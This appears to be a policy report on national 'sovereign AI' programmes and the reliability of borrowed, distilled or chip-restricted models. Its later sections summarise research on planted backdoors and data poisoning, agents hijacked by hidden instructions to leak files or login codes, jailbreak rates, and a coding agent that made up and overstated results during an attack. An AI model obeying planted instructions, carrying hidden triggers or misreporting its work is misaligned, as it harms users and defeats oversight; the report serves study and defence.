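In the contest's first round, in early 2026, the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud, part of the country's dominant internet company, because part of its model came from Alibaba. Naver had scored well, and the decision was disputed.

Naver had used the vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen, including the weights Alibaba had trained. A vision encoder is a separate network that turns pictures into numbers the language model can process. The ministry's rule allowed teams to use open-source designs but required them to reset the weights and train them themselves. Ryu called this "the minimum condition for independence" in The Korea Herald's *Korea’s sovereign AI push stumbles over ‘from scratch’ rule*. The ministry said it was worried about foreign licensing.

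Naver answered that it had built the architecture and inference engine itself and could replace the encoder at any time. Other engineers said that borrowing such parts is standard practice, and that a strict rule would limit the field to the few companies able to train every part themselves. Some observers suspected that an American encoder would have caused less trouble.

The licensing argument is weaker than it looks because Alibaba can't remove weights that Naver has already downloaded. Naver risked losing only future versions and updates. A better argument for the rule is that a team that has never trained a component can't easily find or fix its faults, though this applies much more strongly to the language model itself than to an encoder.

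The rule also measures only one kind of independence. GigaChat's earlier model, which used DeepSeek's code and Sberbank's weights, would apparently pass, while Naver failed with its own architecture and Alibaba's weights. The rule also doesn't count dependence on American chips, which all the Korean teams share. In the newspaper column *Sovereign AI and the limits of autonomy*, Yoo asks what "sovereign" can mean when nobody builds a meaningful AI system in isolation. Yoo still thinks the effort is worthwhile, because a country that controls no underlying model has to accept whatever terms foreign developers set.

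### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has plenty of money but relatively few researchers, and it has used the money to build close ties with American suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski cite about $148 billion in Emirati AI investment at home and abroad since early 2024. A framework agreement with the United States provides for a five-gigawatt AI campus, nearly three times Russia's total data-centre capacity.

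The United Arab Emirates has trained models from scratch and adapted foreign ones. A state research institute in Abu Dhabi pretrained Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion weights, on 3.5 trillion tokens and published it in 2023. In 2025, Abu Dhabi's AI university and the company G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights, which they built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. K2 Think would not count as Emirati under the Korean rule.

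In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, about as many chips as in ByteDance's Malaysian project. In return for its partnership with Washington, the United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. The Emirates therefore control their models and buildings, but they need to stay on good terms with Washington to get more chips.

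### Smaller ambitions

Most governments aim lower, and their choice of starting weights usually follows from what they can afford.

| Country | Model | Starting weights | Chips | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Apertus, 70 billion weights | None | 4,096, for about 6 million chip-hours | A fully open model in over 1,000 languages |
| Singapore | National model, 70 billion weights | Meta's Llama | About 76,000 chip-hours | South-East Asian languages |
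| Ukraine | National model | Google's Gemma | Not disclosed | Ukrainian |
| India | Sarvam's models | None, in the government-backed project | 4,096 H100s for six months | Indian languages, health and education |

India's government selected the startup Sarvam in April 2025 and gave it the use of 4,096 H100s. Running that many chips for six months at 40 per cent utilisation would provide about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, four times what Apertus took. Woodward and Rogoyski say the Indian programme aims to be useful in local services and does not try to match the leading models. India's independence is also limited because it relies on foreign capital and American chips, including those in a supercomputer that the Emirates financed.

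A state that adapts existing models can change its supplier quickly. In November 2025, Singapore's national programme released a version built on Alibaba's Qwen instead of Llama. A few weeks later, Naver lost its place in the Korean contest for using Qwen weights. Singapore cared more about finding the best available base for regional languages than about where it came from.

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that such an adapted model costs single-digit millions of dollars. They also cite CNAS's finding that about 70 per cent of national AI projects involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A government that builds a national data centre to escape American cloud companies mostly ends up depending on a different American supplier.

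### When Washington switched off Fable and Mythos

The American order of 12 June 2026, which applied export licensing to the use of two Anthropic models, showed allied governments that they can lose access to models they use through an API. Companies that used the two models through other firms' cloud platforms lost access too.

The official European response was restrained. Thomas Regnier, the European Commission's spokesperson for technological sovereignty, said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. France reacted more sharply. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Benjamin Haddad, the minister for Europe, wrote that the continent could not remain an open market for technologies that others design,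 finance and control, as quoted in Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*. France's advisory council on AI warned of a possible "kill switch", according to Clubic's *Scandalisé par les restrictions des modèles Fable 5 et Mythos 5* (2026).

Politicians outside government went further. Journal du Net's *L'Europe s'inquiète après la désactivation de Mythos 5 et Fable 5* reported that Gabriel Attal, who leads the French president's party, called Anthropic the Americans' Strait of Hormuz. The British MP Al Carns, who had resigned as armed forces minister that week, said British hospitals had been piloting the model. Geert Wilders, the Dutch far-right leader, wrote that he wanted Fable 5 back.

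G7 leaders met at Évian in France five days after the order and discussed a "trusted partners" arrangement to restore allies' access, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026). Washington's partial exemption of 26 June used the same phrase but mainly helped American organisations.

European researchers saw the episode as a warning but disagreed about how to respond. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted an "Airbus moment", with joint investment in models and chips. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen pointed out that Europe lacks the large data centres and the power for this plan. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe had no chance of matching Mythos and should use data-centre investment and trade threats to win contracts that guarantee access. But a contract could not have helped in June, because the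 law would have obliged Anthropic to break it, so Röttger's plan depends on a promise from the American government rather than from a company.

The shutdown did more to strengthen existing programmes than to create new ones. South Korea's ministry had begun consulting experts about a frontier programme in May, and Frolov had made the Russian case against foreign models in March.

### Control without parity

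Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that small and middle powers can control inference but can't train frontier models. The cost of the largest training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so a state that catches up once has to spend several times as much the next year to stay level. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI and produced all fifty top-ranked models.

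Money alone wouldn't be enough, because the leading companies also have know-how and staff that a government can't hire at scale. Better methods do make it cheaper to reach a given level of ability. A model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 could cost single-digit millions in 2026. A determined state can therefore match last year's models, which is useful but leaves it behind what its adversaries may have.

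One recommendation is to spend tens to hundreds of millions of dollars on domestic servers for sensitive work, fine-tuned national models and people who can test them. Britain's approach is close to this. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. A group of British firms is using Isambard-AI to build an open-weight national model, due in late 2026. Britain doesn't claim to be aiming for parity with the leaders.

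South Korea's frontier programme is the best available test of the argument. By the arithmetic above, its chips could train a model on the scale of the 2025 leaders, and the government's $3.5 billion alone is within the $3 billion to $5 billion that Woodward and Rogoyski give for a frontier cluster. So a rich country with strong companies can probably afford to build one frontier model, but it is much less clear that it can afford a second and third. Seoul's experience with the 95 per cent target suggests how quickly the first would become outdated.

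Others think the frontier matters less. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, a preprint from March, that open models have reached frontier performance and that a government holding the weights controls the capability on its own terms. The second claim is right for any model a state can run, and events in June confirmed it. The first is too strong, because the best open models were still several months behind in tests later in 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that an older model is enough for much defensive work, such as sorting security logs and reviewing code, but they call it a minimum.

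Another shutdown like the one in June is not certain. Anthropic's models came back within weeks, and American companies earn too much abroad to want a repeat. The two researchers respond that governments tend to reuse a tool that has worked once. They compare the situation with GPS, where the possibility of Washington denying the signal was enough to lead Europe, a close ally, to build its own satellite system.

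### If Beijing stops publishing

The fallback for most governments depends on China, because the strongest open weights of 2026 are mostly Chinese. Beijing could restrict future releases through its own export controls, and analysts cited by Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that it might do so if someone used Chinese models to attack Chinese interests. A company might also stop releasing its weights simply because it needs the revenue. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned after the June shutdown that nobody should count on companies to keep releasing them.

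A Chinese restriction would work differently from the American one. A ministry running Kimi K3 on its own servers would keep the model but lose access to its successors. Programmes that adapt Chinese weights, such as Singapore's, would have to switch to another base model or keep using an old one. Programmes that train their own models, such as the Swiss and Korean ones, would lose less, but they could no longer learn from new Chinese designs.

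Washington could close the same route by restricting access to Chinese open models. After reports in July 2026 that it might do so, a group writing for 179 startup founders and companies objected, and then so did a coalition that included Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta. An American rule would not bind a European ministry, but it might stop American cloud companies from hosting the models, and most governments would have trouble running a model the size of Kimi K3 without those companies. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights themselves and buy enough chips to run them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3, which would cost roughly $4.5 million at the Malaysian project's price per chip.

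## How reliable are models built from copied or restricted inputs?

A ministry can test a language model's reliability in four ways. It can measure the model's accuracy on the work it will do, including how often it invents things. It can check whether outsiders can manipulate the model, for instance by hiding instructions in a document. It can search for behaviour that appears only in special circumstances. It can also check whether compressing the model or training it further changes its behaviour.

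Chinese developers work with restricted chips and partly with copied answers. Their models have mostly been easier to manipulate than the best American ones, and several repeat official Chinese positions. Researchers have also shown that hidden behaviour is easy to plant in a model and hard to find. It is much less clear that the restrictions caused any of these faults, because some models from Google and Amazon, which had no such restrictions, are as easy to manipulate.

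### Hidden behaviour in borrowed weights

A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when a particular signal, the trigger, appears in its input. Ordinary tests don't contain the trigger, so they don't reveal the backdoor. Whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor before publishing the weights. An outsider can also try to plant one by posting text on the web that a developer later collects as training data, a method called data poisoning.

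Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much poisoned text an attacker needs to plant a backdoor in a language model. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed in documents that taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

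The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1 per cent. For Apertus that would be 15 billion tokens, which would be hard to post online unnoticed, while almost anyone could post 250 documents. But Apertus was trained on nearly 60 times as much text as the largest models in the experiment, and nobody has shown that 250 documents would still be enough at that scale.

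Writing gibberish is also easy to teach, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor through the whole training pipeline, one meant to make an agent run a command of the attacker's choosing. They pretrained three small models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned, then used clean data to train each model to operate a computer by typing commands. They tried each test prompt 32 times and counted a success if the agent ran the attacker's command at least once.

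| Weights in the model | Success when the trigger was ordinary text | Success when the trigger was a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting an attack as successful if any of 32 tries works makes it look more dependable than it is. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, 92.7 per cent would correspond to a success rate of about 8 per cent on a single try, since 1 − 0.92^32 is 0.93. The true average is somewhat higher because prompts differ. An agent might well ignore the trigger the first time, but would eventually run the command if it met the trigger every day.

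The attacks were more successful on larger models, which is worrying because governments use far larger models than these. Some attacks on the largest model still worked when Hu and colleagues cut the poisoned share to 0.0005 per cent, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in the 250 documents.

Testing the models' abilities would not have exposed the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean one, and never ran the attacker's command on ordinary command-line tasks.

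#### Does further training remove a backdoor?

Experiments suggest that when a state adapts borrowed weights, its own training only partly removes backdoors left by the developer or an outsider. Souly and colleagues found that more pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, at a speed that depended on how they had planted it. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that made a model reveal its confidential instructions. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to sort news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40 per cent of the time. The model sorted articles about as well as one without a backdoor (91.55 per cent correct against 91.68), so its accuracy would have given a new owner no reason to suspect one.

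Specialized methods remove backdoors better than ordinary fine-tuning does. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of this research, reports that one such method made removal more effective even when its users did not know the trigger. The review concludes that ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors.

#### Can a scanner find one?

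The same review describes a Microsoft scanner that looks for triggers without knowing them in advance. It detected 36 of 41 models with a simple backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. That is a small sample, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about one time in 18. The tested models had 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner may also miss triggers that vary or depend on context. The ordinary-text trigger that worked best for Hu and colleagues was roughly of this kind, a family of similar phrases instead of one fixed string.

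Other tools give an investigator clues but not conclusive evidence. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a method on a version of Llama 2 that misbehaves when a prompt begins with a tag about deployment. The method ranked phrases about deployment first, but none of them set off the backdoor.

All these experiments used models that researchers had deliberately poisoned. The results show what a developer or an outsider could do to published weights, not that anyone has done it to a model that governments use. A state that trains its own model avoids the risk of tampering by a foreign developer, but it is still exposed to data poisoning because it trains on the same web data as everyone else. It can at least search its training data for suspicious documents, which a state that has only the weights cannot do.

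Some buyers may not know that they are running borrowed weights. The House Committee on Homeland Security points out that a company can download a model, adapt and rename it, and build it into other products without saying where it came from. According to *Red Lines*, a CNAS report on Chinese AI (Remler, 2026), two leading American coding tools had integrated models from Zhipu. Users found out partly because Chinese characters appeared in their code.

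### What a student model picks up from its teacher

Distillation could pass on faults that nobody would notice by reading the training data. In 2025 researchers reported an effect called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love cats and had it write only sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers then became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning depends on LoRA, a training method that uses less compute by freezing the original weights and training two narrow matrices beside them. The effect appeared when the matrices were of middling width, faded when they were very narrow or very wide, and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

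How much of the teacher's preference the student picked up also depended on the prompt. In one series of experiments, an untrained Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, the student mentioned them in up to 50.4 per cent, but only when the prompt began with the same standard instruction as the training examples. With no instruction, it mentioned them in about 13 per cent.

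A ministry that adapts a model on a small budget is likely to use LoRA, so the effect can occur. But the influence fades when the opening instruction changes, which makes it a poor way to corrupt a foreign model on purpose. The teacher in these experiments was also a copy of the student with an added instruction. When a Chinese company trains its own model on Claude's answers, the teacher and student are different models, so these results provide little evidence about that case.

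Plain mistakes are probably the bigger problem. Software can filter out a teacher model's wrong answers in mathematics or programming, but it can't check whether a summary of a diplomatic cable is fair, so the student model is more likely to learn errors from that kind of work. The student may also learn to sound better informed than it is, because a small model copies a way of reasoning more easily than it copies facts.

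#### Lost safety training

The evidence that distilled models lose safety training is indirect. Remler reports that refusals of harmful biology questions fell sharply when several Chinese companies moved to reasoning models. The refusal rate dropped from 98 to 6 per cent for Tencent's models, from 96 to 7 for ByteDance's and from 34 to less than 1 for MiniMax's, and recovered only after public benchmarks had exposed the fall. Remler attributes the fall to developers adding safety measures to each model separately and not carrying them over. Training on copied reasoning could have contributed, but these figures do not separate its effect from that of the companies' own choices.

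#### Deliberately altered answers

The NSA, CISA and FBI advised developers to alter the answers they give suspected distillers, but published no measurement of how this affects the distillers' models. A developer could go further and plant a particular behaviour in those models. Souly and colleagues found that in fine-tuning, as in pretraining, the success of poisoning depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. A modest number of altered answers might therefore affect a distilled model that also learned from millions of unaltered ones.

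Nobody has publicly shown a developer doing this. If it worked, a Singaporean or Ukrainian programme that adapted the copying company's open weights would also inherit the fault, without having copied anything itself.

### Can an outsider take control of the model?

A language model that works as an agent reads emails, web pages and files, any of which can contain instructions from someone other than its user. CAISI tests for what it calls agent hijacking by giving the agent an ordinary task and planting a malicious instruction in the data it will read. In one test, the planted instruction is to send all of the user's cloud files to a stranger. The score is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wants.

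In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on the leading American models. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent deceptive emails, downloaded and ran malicious software, and gave away login details. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that in one test R1 tried to pass on the user's two-factor login codes in 37 per cent of attempts, compared with 4 per cent for the American models.

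CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that the model ignores its refusal training. With it, R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests and the American models answered 8 per cent. The hijacking result matters more for a military user, because hijacking makes a model act against its user. Refusals mainly stop the user from doing harm, and an army may want to remove them anyway.

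These figures are for models from the first eight months of 2025. Remler was still citing the twelvefold difference in June 2026 as a general fact about DeepSeek agents, but a newer Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, had much better results the following month. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on it, using emails, calendar entries and documents to pursue four malicious goals, and none succeeded.

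Developers can train a model to withstand attacks that are already public, so CAISI also used software that searched for new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 withstood these attacks longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not as long as the American closed models. CAISI used one malicious goal for this part and says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open models.

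GLM-5.2 refused less consistently. It turned down most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used jailbreaks, but it never refused in ten tasks that required building a working attack step by step. According to CAISI and its British counterpart, the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting such work either. The House committees' report puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's newest open-weight model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

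The comparison slightly favours the American models because CAISI tested them in July with the filters that their developers run alongside them, while open weights come without any. The results fairly reflect what a ministry gets if it downloads an open model and runs it unchanged, but they are a less fair measure of how well the developer trained the model. A ministry could also add its own filters.

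### Politically shaped answers

Chinese law requires AI services to reflect "socialist core values", and the effect is measurable. CAISI asked models 190 questions about China's history, politics and foreign relations, in English and Chinese, and counted how often the answers matched misleading talking points of the Chinese Communist Party. Remler and Ticong report these scores:

| Model | In Chinese | In English |
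|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 9.3% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 (May 2025) | 25.7% | 15.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (August 2025) | 12% | 5% |
| American models | 1.4–3.6%, both languages | |

The scores in the table don't support Remler's conclusion that Chinese models move closer to the Party with each new and better version, because V3.1 came out after R1-0528 and echoed the Party less than half as often. Remler also counts Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, as part of the trend. CAISI found that this model matched about 26 per cent of talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English, but it used a larger set of questions and warned against comparing the scores directly with the earlier ones. On the new questions, Kimi K2 Thinking was about as censored in Chinese as R1-0528, which suggests that censorship has stayed high rather than risen steadily.

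CAISI ran the models on its own computers, so the bias is in the weights rather than in a filter on the company's website. A foreign ministry that downloads a Chinese model therefore gets the bias too. According to Remler, Estonia's foreign intelligence service reported that R1 distorted facts about Estonia. The censorship may also hurt the Chinese government. The PLA has asked suppliers for systems that predict unrest and political tension from the news, and a model that repeats Beijing's account of a dispute is likely to be bad at explaining why other governments see it differently.

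#### Worse code on sensitive subjects

Political training may affect non-political work. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 was more likely to write code with severe security flaws if the request mentioned a subject the Party considers sensitive. The likelihood rose by up to 50 per cent, in the wording Remler quotes.

The increase is relative, so if a fifth of the model's ordinary programs had such a flaw, the worst sensitive subject would raise the share to 30 per cent. "Up to" also means that most subjects had a smaller effect. The result doesn't show that anyone intended it. Remler allows that some political behaviour may emerge from the training data without a developer putting it there, and a model trained to avoid certain subjects could plausibly get worse at anything that mentions them. A government in Taiwan that used R1 to write software would suffer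 the same harm whether or not the effect was intended.

### Invented answers in military and intelligence work

Language models sometimes state falsehoods as fact. The ChatBIT team built a military model because of this problem, and other PLA writers doubt that current models are accurate enough for combat.

PLA researchers complain of a shortage of military training text, which probably makes the problem worse. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that models attacking a simulated company did much worse in phases for which they had seen little training data. Military secrets rarely appear in public text, so a model will tend to be weakest on the questions staff officers most need help with.

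The clearest case of a model making up results in a real operation involves an American model. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked the company's coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations by describing the work as defensive testing. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, including finding weaknesses, stealing login details and sorting data, and a few of the break-ins succeeded. It also overstated its findings and made up results, so the operators had to check them by hand.

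When a model reports a stolen password, hackers can quickly check it by trying to log in. An intelligence analyst may have no way to check an invented claim about a foreign commander's plans, and the claim could stay in the files for years. A unit that uses a model for analysis therefore needs a lower rate of invented claims than one that uses it for hacking, and will find that rate harder to measure.

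Models used as agents can also act on instructions that nobody gave. Moonshot's release notes for Kimi K3 warn that the model may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf if a request is ambiguous, and advise users to set explicit limits. The PLA has asked for DeepSeek in a system that commands a group of unmanned vehicles, where such a decision would be hard to reverse.

### What does a shortage of chips cost?

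Compression is the most direct way to save chips, and at 8 bits per weight it seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits instead of the original 16, as Z.ai appears to do for its own customers, and matched Z.ai's published scores on a science benchmark and a mathematics benchmark. The check did not cover security, so a compressed model could in principle be easier to hijack even if it answers exam questions as well as before.

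GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower on CAISI's mathematics tests when CAISI left out a short formatting instruction that Z.ai recommends. A ministry that downloads the weights but doesn't follow the developer's setup instructions could lose more accuracy than it would by halving the memory the model uses.

Choosing a smaller model lowers performance much more. The 7-billion-weight model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored 22 points below R1 on graduate-level science.

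Remler found that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu say very little about whether they have tested their models against jailbreaks and hijacking, while their American competitors document such tests. Chip shortages are a poor explanation for thin safety testing, since testing takes few chips. Chinese regulators require a security assessment before a public launch, but much of it concerns political content, and developers will naturally focus on the tests they have to pass.

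### Are restricted models worse than unrestricted ones?

The poisoning experiments compared poisoned models with clean ones that were otherwise the same. No one has run a similar experiment on restrictions, training a model once with plentiful chips and its own data and again with few chips and copied answers. Comparisons between companies' models are the next best evidence, but most studies compare against only the strongest American models. An influential early result, which Remler cites, is that 77 per cent of attempted hijackings and similar attacks worked against R1 and 27 per cent against OpenAI's o1-preview. A comparison of two models can't show whether the difference has to do with China, chips or only OpenAI.

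*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. An attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and did not reveal it to the user. The participants did not know which model they were attacking.

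At least some attacks succeeded against every model. The success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5 per cent of attempts, and highest against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5 per cent. Against Moonshot's Kimi K2 it was 4.8 per cent. The researchers then replayed about 2,700 successful attacks against each model and two others that had not taken part.

| Model | Developer | Replayed attacks that succeeded |
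|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Alibaba | 53% |
| Nova 1 Premier | Amazon | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 45% |
| Kimi K2, without reasoning | Moonshot | 35% |
| Kimi K2, with reasoning | Moonshot | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 2.5% |

Google and Amazon could buy or make all the chips they wanted, and their weaker models did no better than the Chinese ones. General ability did not explain much either. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on graduate-level science, yet attackers in the competition succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini as against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that robustness depends more on the model family and how its developer trains it than on raw capability. Several authors work for companies whose models were tested, including Anthropic, but the blind design limits how much that could have affected the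 results.

The differences among these low rates are large in practice. If attempts are independent and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker has a 39 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.995^100). At 4.8 per cent per attempt, that chance is above 99 per cent. Real attackers would do less well, because participants in the competition could read the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for.

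Kimi K2 was 5 points easier to hijack without reasoning than with it. Reasoning uses extra computing for every answer, so a ministry with too few chips might turn it off, which could make its agents less secure. The two versions also differ in their training, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

Robustness can also improve quickly when a developer works on it. Replayed attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro about a third as often as against its predecessor, and GLM-5.2 withstood every public attack less than a year after CAISI reported poor results for DeepSeek. A state that uses another developer's weights gets only the robustness achieved by the release date, and has to make further improvements itself or wait for the next version.
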